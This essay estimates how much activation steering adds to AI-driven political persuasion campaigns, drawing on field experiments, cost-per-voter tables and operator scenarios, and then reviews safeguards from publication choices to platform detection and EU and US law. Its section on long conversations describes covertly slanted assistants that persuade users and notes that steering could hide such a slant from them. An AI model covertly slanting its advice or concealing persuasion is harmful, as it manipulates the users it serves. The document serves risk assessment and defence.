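An operator who adopts steering may change the model, the prompt and the amount of staff work at once. An assessor doesn't have to separate these changes, but can estimate how many people the steered campaign would persuade and subtract the estimate for the best campaign the operator could run without steering. The result is rough, but anyone who doubts one of the numbers can replace it and recalculate.

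### Four numbers to multiply

The estimate for either campaign is

people persuaded = people reached × share who pay attention × effect on those who do × share of the effect that lasts

The people reached are everyone shown the message at least once. The effect is the net share of attentive people the message moves to the campaign's side. The last number is how much of that effect remains on the day that matters, such as election day.

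Take an illustrative campaign that reaches a million people, of whom 10% pay attention, with an effect of one percentage point:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1,000 people

If 40% of the effect lasts, the campaign ends up with 400 people. The uplift from steering is then

uplift = people persuaded by the steered campaign − people persuaded by the best unsteered campaign

Suppose steering makes the messages 20% more persuasive, which raises the effect from 1 point to 1.2. The campaign would then persuade another 200 people at first, or 80 after the effect decays. If the operator instead doubled the campaign's reach and kept the old messages, it would persuade another 1,000 at first, or 400 after decay.

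The number of people a campaign persuades is its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness, so a 20% increase in either has the same effect. But reach can change far more in practice. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

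A 20% gain is also generous. Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 to tailor messages. A generic message moved opinion by 6.2 points, and the largest additional gain from tailoring compatible with their data was 0.9 points, or about 15%.

### Choosing the inputs

Platforms usually report impressions, which count every time a message appears, so the number of people reached can be much smaller. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that the average Facebook user in the study had 132 political advertisements appear in their feed in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. If a single campaign showed its material to each person that often, a million impressions would reach about 7,600 people.

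The share who pay attention depends on what counts as attention. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes a large digital campaign in which people clicked on 1% of the promoted news stories, but 53% of the videos played for at least two seconds while at least half visible. The only justification for the 10% in the example is that it lies between these figures. Whichever definition an assessor chooses, they must use an effect measured in people who paid that kind of attention, because two seconds of a video won't persuade as many people as the whole video.

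*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, is the most useful source for the size of the effect. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, who answered questions immediately after watching an advertisement. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. The standard error was also 0.7, so the true average could be zero or as high as about 2 points. The effects hardly differed between parties, between attacks and promotions, or between closely fought states and others. This is a further reason not to expect much from matching a message to its audience.

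Opinions on policies are easier to change than votes for well-known candidates. Chatbots have shifted views on college fees for illegal immigrants by more than 13 points, but moved people by only a couple of points when arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to one of the researchers quoted in Scientific American. An assessor should therefore use the effect measured in experiments on the kind of opinion the campaign targets.

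Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for lower college fees for illegal immigrants and surveyed people again five weeks later. Support for the policy rose by about 13 points at first and was still up by about 5 points in the second survey, so roughly 38% of the effect remained. On an average of three questions about immigration, however, 57% remained. The example's assumption that 40% of the effect lasts is reasonable for a month, but less would probably remain from a message seen half a year before an election.

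#### What whole campaigns have achieved

Field experiments measure how a real campaign affects people who are free to ignore it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments from the United States and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. The paper's nine new experiments also averaged zero.

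They found effects in two rare situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

Aggarwal and colleagues studied much heavier advertising. Over eight months in 2020, a left-leaning organisation called Acronym spent $8.9 million on digital advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters and showed them to the others an average of 754 times each. Turnout in the two groups differed by 0.06 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The campaign seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned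 toward Trump. The researchers could not observe whom anyone voted for, so the experiment doesn't show how many people switched candidates.

Even those small changes in turnout were expensive. The campaign was aimed at 3.3 million voters, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, or about $2.68 for each of them. If Acronym spent equally on everyone, each extra Biden-leaning voter cost about

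$2.68 ÷ 0.004 = $670

This figure is very uncertain, and it leaves out the Trump-leaning voters who stayed home. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the election result.

In a study of nearly 63,000 people, Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from some participants' Facebook or Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout, opinions of Trump or votes. Advertisements cost $25.10 per thousand impressions, and the results rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. A million impressions therefore gained at most about 750 net votes, and perhaps none.

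These results give a rough upper limit for the example. Its estimate of 400 people per million reached comes from multiplying guesses, but it is not obviously too low. A campaign aimed at undecided voters might persuade more people, however, because only about a quarter of the presidential advertisements on Facebook aimed to persuade, and most people saw advertisements from the party they already supported.

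#### Laboratory effects outside the laboratory

The most tempting mistake is to multiply the effect from a survey experiment by the number of people a campaign reaches. Participants in the experiment are sure to see the message, but people the campaign reaches may not.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would survive if people saw the same video as an advertisement on YouTube that they couldn't skip. The typical answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applied to a lasting effect of 5 points and a million viewers, these figures give

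1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.14 = 7,000 people

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500 people

The Facebook experiment makes the higher number look doubtful for a presidential vote, though it might be right for an obscure policy. An assessor who uses such a discount should not also reduce the estimate for people who ignore the campaign, since the discount already accounts for them.

The estimate also depends on who the participants are. Velez and colleagues tested conversations about basic income with members of a paid survey panel, and DeepSeek's model moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. Among the registered voters who had used their assistant for months, one open conversation on the same subject moved opinion by 0.36. The set-ups differed, but people who take surveys for money may be unusually easy to persuade.

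### What one persuaded voter costs

A campaign has a budget, so the cost per persuaded voter is often more informative than the total number persuaded. Chen and colleagues calculate this cost by dividing the cost of each view or conversation by its lasting effect. They compared a video advertisement with three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
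|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot comes out cheaper because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its survey value, the most pessimistic answer any expert gave, but did not cut the chatbot's effect at all. With the typical answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

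Some difference in treatment is fair, since a person who replies to a chatbot is already paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people from the survey panel engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta did. If the chatbot's real effect were half its survey effect, its cost would double from $48 to $74 to between $96 and $148, and its advantage would mostly disappear. Newer models would lower the cost again. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion on college fees about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did. These experiments measured only immediate effects, but if that advantage lasted, it would cut the original cost by about a third.

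Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. The paid panel had about 110,000 American members, enough to gain 5,500 votes.

On these figures, steering could also save only a little money. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and almost all of the remaining $3.63 went on finding someone to talk to. If steering made the chatbot 4% more persuasive, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $71.

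### Three operators

The same formula gives very different results for different operators. The table uses illustrative inputs throughout to compare a state broadcaster, a commercial influence firm, and a lone operator who knows nothing about the target culture.

| | State broadcaster | Commercial firm | Lone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who pay attention | 20% | 10% | 10% |
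| Effect, best unsteered campaign | 1.00 points | 1.00 points | 0.83 points |
| Effect, steered campaign | 1.02 points | 1.05 points | 1.00 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| People persuaded without steering | 4,000 | 200 | about 7 |
| People persuaded with steering | 4,080 | 210 | 8 |
| Uplift | 80 | 10 | about 1 |

The state broadcaster gets the smallest proportional gain, 2%, because it can hire people who know the audience. The firm's 5% gain is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments, where personalisation added 0.43 points in conversations that moved opinion by roughly 10 points.

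The lone operator's 20% is the estimated gain from steering over prompting alone. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, a badly mismatched message was half as effective as a generic one. Suppose an operator who knows nothing about a country starts at the same disadvantage, with an effect of 0.5 points where a well-fitted message would achieve 1. If a prompt that names the country and describes its concerns closes two thirds of the gap, the effect rises to 0.83. If steering closes the rest, the effect rises by another 20%, to 1. The steered campaign is then twice as effective as the operator's own unaided writing, but most of the improvement comes from the prompt.

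Steering therefore gives the lone operator the largest proportional increase in people persuaded but the smallest absolute increase. Even if the prompt persuaded no one and steering accounted for the whole effect, the uplift would be four people. It would become substantial only if the operator's material spread far beyond the usual audience. With a reach of 2 million instead of 20,000, the uplift in the table would be about 130 people.

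These estimates are per campaign. If a published method were useful to a thousand lone operators, together they would persuade about 1,300 more people than they would without it, compared with 80 more for the broadcaster. Someone deciding whether to publish a method has to estimate how many people would use it as well as how much it would help each of them.

The uplift can also be negative. If the lone operator left a commercial model for an open-weight one in order to steer its activations, and the new model's messages were a quarter less persuasive, the effect after steering would be

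0.83 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.75 points

This is lower than the operator's previous 0.83 points, so a sensible operator would stay with the commercial model unless the provider kept closing the account.

For the firm, the unsteered campaign should include message testing on real people, since many campaigns already do it. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences in how well they persuaded. Campaigns can also use tests to decide whom to approach. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the group Working America used early field experiments to choose its targets in one state, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by targeting with polls and intuition. A value profile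 could not plausibly add nearly that many, though few covert foreign operators could run such experiments.

### Saved labour

Steering could save an operator money or time without making any message more persuasive. An assessor should count these savings separately, in dollars or hours. If the operator uses them to reach more people, the formula's figure for reach already includes their effect, and adding the savings again would count them twice.

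Suppose a translator charges $50 for an article. A chatbot translates it for almost nothing, but an editor paid $20 an hour needs ten minutes to check the result. Steering cuts the checking to eight minutes because the text needs fewer cultural corrections. These prices and times are assumptions, and wages vary widely between countries.

| Method | Cost per article | Cost of 8,913 articles |
|---|---|---|
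| Translator | $50.00 | $446,000 |
| Chatbot, ten-minute check | $3.33 | $30,000 |
| Steered model, eight-minute check | $2.67 | $24,000 |

The last column uses Anthropic's count of articles on the French advertising agency's fake news sites. Replacing translators with an ordinary chatbot would save about $416,000, which is nearly all of the total saving, and steering would save roughly another $6,000.

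If the firm spent the $6,000 on advertising at $100 per persuaded voter, it would gain about 60 people, six times its gain from better messages. This assumes that the firm can buy advertisements without exposing itself and that steering reduces checking. Steering might instead increase checking, since a rating model rated the arguments in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's steered advice weaker than those in prompted advice. An assessor could test this by timing editors as they correct both kinds of text.

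An operator could also use the saved hours to publish twice as many articles, but these may not reach twice as many people.

### Which input moves the answer most

An assessor can find the most important input by varying each one over a plausible range while keeping the others fixed. The next table shows this for the illustrative campaign, which persuades 400 people after decay.

| Input | Low value | High value | People persuaded |
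|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 4 to 800 |
| Share who pay attention | 1% | 53% | 40 to 2,120 |
| Effect on those who do | 0 points | 2.1 points | 0 to 840 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 36% | 57% | 360 to 570 |
| Gain from steering | 0% | 20% | 400 to 480 |

The values for reach range from the audience of a small Telegram channel to that of the largest outlet that published the fake Iranian journalists. The other ranges come from the experiments described above. The highest figure for attention includes anyone who saw two seconds of a video, so the estimate of 2,120 is almost certainly too high.

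Reach changes the estimate by a factor of 200, attention by a factor of 53, and steering by a factor of at most 1.2. The message's persuasive effect could also be zero, as in the average field experiment, in which case the campaign would persuade nobody, however many people saw the message and however well it fit them.

An evaluator who has time to improve only one estimate should therefore find out how many real people the operator can reach. A more precise measurement of the gain from steering would help less, unless the operator already has a large and attentive audience.

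### What could overturn the estimate

#### Effects that build up

The formula treats a campaign as a single push, but operators can repeat their messages for years. Researchers generally accept that repeated exposure to partisan media has a cumulative effect, and also that each exposure's effect fades, as Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion*. The two together set a limit. If each month's messages add 1 point and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month, the total levels off at

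1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 points

Without any fading, it would reach 12 points after a year.

The field evidence is closer to the lower figure. Weekly surveys showed no clear upward trend during the eight weeks that Velez and colleagues' assistant covertly argued about basic income. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. If each of the 754 impressions in the Acronym campaign had permanently added even 0.01 points to turnout among Biden-leaning voters, the total would have been about 7.5 points instead of 0.4. Neither experiment lasted longer than eight months, so a society's values could still change slowly over many years.

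#### Close elections

A small number of people can decide a close election. Someone who switches from one of two candidates to the other changes the margin by two votes. The 80 additional people persuaded by the broadcaster's steered campaign could therefore change it by 160 votes, but only if all of them live where the election is held, vote, and switch candidates.

The chance that this matters depends on how close the result is likely to be. Suppose that the margin could fall anywhere between a 50,000-vote win and a 50,000-vote defeat, with every result equally likely. The chance that 160 votes change the winner is then

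160 ÷ 100,000 = 0.16%

The same calculation gives 8% for all 4,000 people the broadcaster persuades without steering. A close election is therefore a good reason to worry about the broadcaster's campaign, but steering adds very little to the danger.

#### Long conversations

Conversations persuade far more than posts. The 5 points that remained after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' experiment are more than 12 times the lasting effect in the illustrative campaign, which is 0.4 points. But an operator first has to get people to talk. If a million people see an invitation and 73 in every 8,253 accept, the campaign persuades

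1,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 440 people

This is about the same as the 400 people persuaded by posts, because so few accept the invitation.

A company or government that runs a popular assistant doesn't have this problem. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert assistant moved support on a basic income of $1,500 a month toward its side by an estimated 1 percentage point. Among a million users, that would be 10,000 people, although the data are compatible with a range from 16,000 people moving away from the assistant's side to 37,000 moving toward it. If steering made the assistant 4% more persuasive than a hidden instruction does, the uplift would be 400 people, five times the state broadcaster's.

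Steering could help such a deployer more by avoiding detection than by making the assistant more persuasive. People with the covert assistant were somewhat more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Suppose that a noticeable slant eventually drives away a tenth of the million users. The deployer would then persuade 1,000 fewer people, so hiding the slant completely would add more than twice as many people as the 4% gain in persuasiveness. No published experiment appears to have tested whether users notice a slant less often when it comes from steering than when it comes from a prompt.

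## Choosing safeguards and deciding what to publish

Authors of steering methods, AI companies, platforms and governments can each make misuse harder, but no single measure covers all four routes to harm.

| Measure | Who decides | Fitted messages | Fake personas | Simulated audiences | Slanted assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding code or vectors | Authors | Short delay | Short delay | Short delay | Short delay |
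| Testing persuasion before release | AI companies | Gives warning | Little | No | Gives warning |
| Monitoring accounts | AI companies | Own service only | Own service only | Own service only | Own service only |
| Removing coordinated fake accounts | Platforms | Cuts reach | Yes | No | No |
| Labels and advertising rules | Governments | Mainly open or paid messages | Little | No | Little |
| Auditing assistants | Governments, outside researchers | No | No | No | Yes |

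### What authors release

Researchers who develop a steering method can decide separately whether to publish the code, the vectors, the country profiles and the examples used to build the vectors. Dao-Sy and colleagues printed DISCA's full algorithm and settings. Dang and colleagues linked to their code and dilemmas but released the vectors and dilemmas for research use only.

That condition mostly restricts people who would have used the vectors honestly. It may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation, including one that wants to build a health assistant for Vietnam, but a covert operator can ignore it or rebuild the vectors without the release. The survey data are public, the paper's appendix gives the prompt that produced the draft dilemmas, and the vectors were made with a published toolkit called Dialz. The computing also costs little, so a competent engineer could probably rebuild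 them within days.

Withholding the material would also make mistakes harder to find. Dang and colleagues published their country profiles, so readers can see that the Danish and Mexican ones contain doubtful claims about happiness. Gao and colleagues could compare a vector's effects on multiple-choice answers and written responses only because someone else had published it. Authors have the least reason to withhold country profiles, which anyone can write from survey averages.

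The case for withholding is stronger for data on how people react to political messages, or models trained on such data. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, open-weight models gained much more persuasiveness from a reply-picking model trained on people's reactions than from personalisation. An operator can't rebuild such a model from a public survey. Authors could share such data or models only with researchers who apply, although this would slow independent checks and favour applicants from well-known universities.

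#### A misuse statement that others can check

The ethics section by Dao-Sy and colleagues discusses minorities and stereotypes but not propaganda. The "dual-use" warning by Dang and colleagues is too general to test. A statement for their vectors that names an actor, a route, a comparison and the evidence might read:

The most likely misuser is a commercial influence firm that already runs open-weight models and writes covert posts for Vietnamese readers. The vectors could help it fit messages to those readers' values, but it could instead describe Vietnam's survey averages in a prompt or fine-tune the model. On multiple-choice dilemmas, adding a vector to such a prompt brought Qwen3-4B much closer to four countries' survey positions, but Gemma-3-4B came closer to Vietnam's position with the prompt alone than with both. Nobody has compared the vectors with fine-tuning or tested whether steered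 text is more persuasive to Vietnamese readers. A firm could probably rebuild the vectors from public data in a few days. If steered messages move opinion at least one percentage point more than prompted ones in an experiment in Vietnam, later vectors will go only to researchers who apply for them.

Writing this takes very little work, and a reviewer can challenge any part of it. For example, someone who knows the Vietnamese influence market might name a likelier actor or argue that one percentage point is too high a threshold.

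### What AI companies test and monitor

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, included persuasion as one of four risk categories, but the company removed it in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.

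OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has since brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks it lists, and explicitly includes influence operations. But the framework sets risk levels only for other risks, such as cyberattacks, and for manipulation the company prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A propaganda campaign could matter a great deal without traceably causing either.

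Google has moved toward testing models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause additional severe harm. Google advises against very costly protection of such a model's weights, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

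Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. An assessment of steering needs a different baseline, because propagandists already have ordinary chatbots. A model could cross Google's threshold even if steering made it no more persuasive.

The experimental design described by Google DeepMind (2026) could still help. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a condition with or without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Adding two groups, one that talks to a model given a written country profile and one that talks to a value-steered model, would provide the comparison missing from the published research. This would be expensive because detecting small differences takes thousands of participants.

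Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. The company's threat reports, which describe the accounts it has banned, show its work against influence operations more clearly.

#### Whether monitoring is enough

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for a closed service. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is, but not whether a customer has a radio station or a thousand fake accounts. Monitoring also has a better record than testing, since it exposed most of the AI-assisted operations known from 2026. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to monitor, so any test for persuasion is most useful before release.

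Refusals are a limited safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort. Companies also need to share such leads because, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), operators seldom stay on one platform.

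Monitoring costs honest customers some privacy, and it will sometimes flag them by mistake. Suppose that 100 of a company's million customers run influence operations, and that its software flags 90% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags

100 × 0.9 = 90 operators

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 other customers

Only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to an operator, so the company needs people to review flagged accounts before it bans any. Cultural steering could easily look suspicious, because a researcher who runs four personas for each of 20 countries sends prompts in the voices of 80 invented people, as someone with 80 fake accounts might.

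### What platforms can act on

A platform can act on fake accounts without knowing which model wrote their posts, because steering doesn't hide the fact that they act together.

This is why Schroeder and colleagues, in their *Science* paper on AI swarms, want platforms to search continuously for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. That way, platforms would not have to decide which political claims are true. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. Their other proposals include standard persuasion tests for leading models and a public observatory that reports incidents.

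Schroeder and colleagues raise serious doubts about their own proposals and don't measure the effect of any of them. Real protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and operators can train their agents to imitate them. A swarm could manipulate the feedback behind the shields by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents'. Platforms may also be reluctant to search for fake accounts, because these raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The paper therefore suggests that advertisers and app stores drop platforms that don't comply. But it warns that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may block good rules.

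These problems are worse where platforms invest little in moderation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which includes case studies of Mali and Ethiopia, reports that platforms have rarely prioritized African contexts in moderation, although they hold much of the data needed to detect coordination. Moderation can also provoke a government. Uganda's authorities blocked social media during the 2021 elections after a platform removed accounts linked to them.

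Identity checks would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but they could expose people who need to hide from the state. In Egypt, opponents of the government used accounts without personal details to reduce the risk of reprisals. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore recommend letting people prove that they are real while posting under a pseudonym, with strong legal protection against unmasking. Even a perfect check would miss operations that use real people, such as the "media army" that Ethiopia's government organises and the activists and influencers it pays.

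Platforms also can't reach every audience. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common news source in 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. False stories can pass from a phone to a radio talk show, where listeners won't see a platform's warning label. Supporting local radio and fact-checkers may therefore help more in such places than adding another detector. Asking social media users to think about accuracy is cheap and has some experimental support. In Kenya and Nigeria, it reduced their intention to share false claims about COVID-19.

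### What the law requires

Since 10 October 2025, the European Union's regulation on political advertising (2024/900) has required labels that identify an advertisement's sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data and gave explicit consent. They may not use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to profile people. The regulation bars most sponsors outside the EU from political advertising in the three months before a vote.

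A message fitted to a national average uses no data about individual readers, so the targeting rules probably don't affect steering. The ban on foreign sponsors matters more because it limits how an operation can pay to reach people, but it works only if someone identifies the sponsor. The regulation has also badly hurt honest advertisers. Google and Meta responded to it by no longer accepting political advertisements in the EU, so small parties and charities lost a cheap way to reach people.

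The EU's AI Act covers other parts of the problem, and its duties started at different times:

- Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A mild slant in an assistant's advice would probably not meet this test.
- Since 2 August 2025, it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must assess systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of these risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the code.
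- It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission later proposed extra time for some systems already on the market, so developers need to check which date applies to them. Published text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exception that a fake newspaper could try to claim.

The EU's Digital Services Act targets distribution more directly. Since 2023 it has required the largest platforms to conduct yearly assessments of risks such as coordinated manipulation and to give approved researchers access to data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*.

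The United States has no comparable federal law. According to The Regulatory Review, the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign messages. The commission's authority doesn't extend to foreign governments or influence firms abroad. Prosecutors instead bring individual cases under laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves as automated, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Any broader federal law would have to respect the First Amendment, which strongly protects anonymous political speech.

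Labelling duties also took effect in China on 1 September 2025 and in South Korea on 22 January 2026. Covert operators have a strong reason to leave the labels off, and labels may have little effect even when they appear, just as warnings didn't cancel the advantage of targeting in the experiments by Carrella and colleagues.

### Acting on content or on distribution

The illustrative campaign from the uplift estimate shows why safeguards on distribution usually have more potential than safeguards on steering. Under the most generous assumption about steering, the campaign persuades 480 people in an audience of one million. If a safeguard eliminates the benefit of steering but the operator can still use an ordinary chatbot, the campaign persuades 400, a reduction of 17%. If a platform removes the accounts after they have reached half their audience, the campaign persuades 240.

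Measures that target distribution also work against human writers and private models. But someone has to find the accounts in time, and an operator with a friendly broadcaster doesn't need accounts.

Slanted assistants are the exception because their users come to them directly, so there are no fake accounts to remove and outsiders can check only the content. Colville and colleagues' tests of the Malaysian assistant NurAI show that such checks can work. To measure how often a slant appears, auditors have to ask each question many times in the users' own languages. It would be reasonable to expect this of a national health service, but it would be a heavy burden for a start-up with three employees.

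### What restrictions cost poorly served countries

Restricting steering leaves users with a model's default values, which are Western rather than neutral. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that the countries this default serves worst are also the least able to correct it by other means. The state broadcaster that a restriction is meant to stop can afford to fine-tune a model, while a hospital in Ethiopia may not have the data or staff to do so.

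This is a strong argument against restricting open models, survey data or country prompts, because doing so might leave a local developer with no affordable way to change the defaults. It is a weaker argument against withholding one set of vectors, because the evidence that steering adds little for a propagandist also suggests that it adds little for the hospital. An assessor who compares steering with a good prompt when estimating harm should do the same when estimating benefit.

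National averages can also hurt people within the country. In two sets of tests, at least one of the four personas lost out in slightly more than half of the dilemmas, by DISCA's scoring. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that careless use could build a harmful majority view into a model. They say DISCA should not drive decisions about individuals in healthcare or family matters, which rules out some of what a hospital assistant might do.

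The Western default fits many of the same people even worse, so none of this justifies keeping it. A better response is to let users see and change the values an assistant has been given. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend using a person's own stated preferences where possible and sending decisions with serious consequences to an expert. The hospital assistant could tell a family that it has assumed they put an ageing parent's safety before independence, and ask whether that is right. A deployer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer this information, but an auditor could compare the values the deployer states with the advice the assistant gives.
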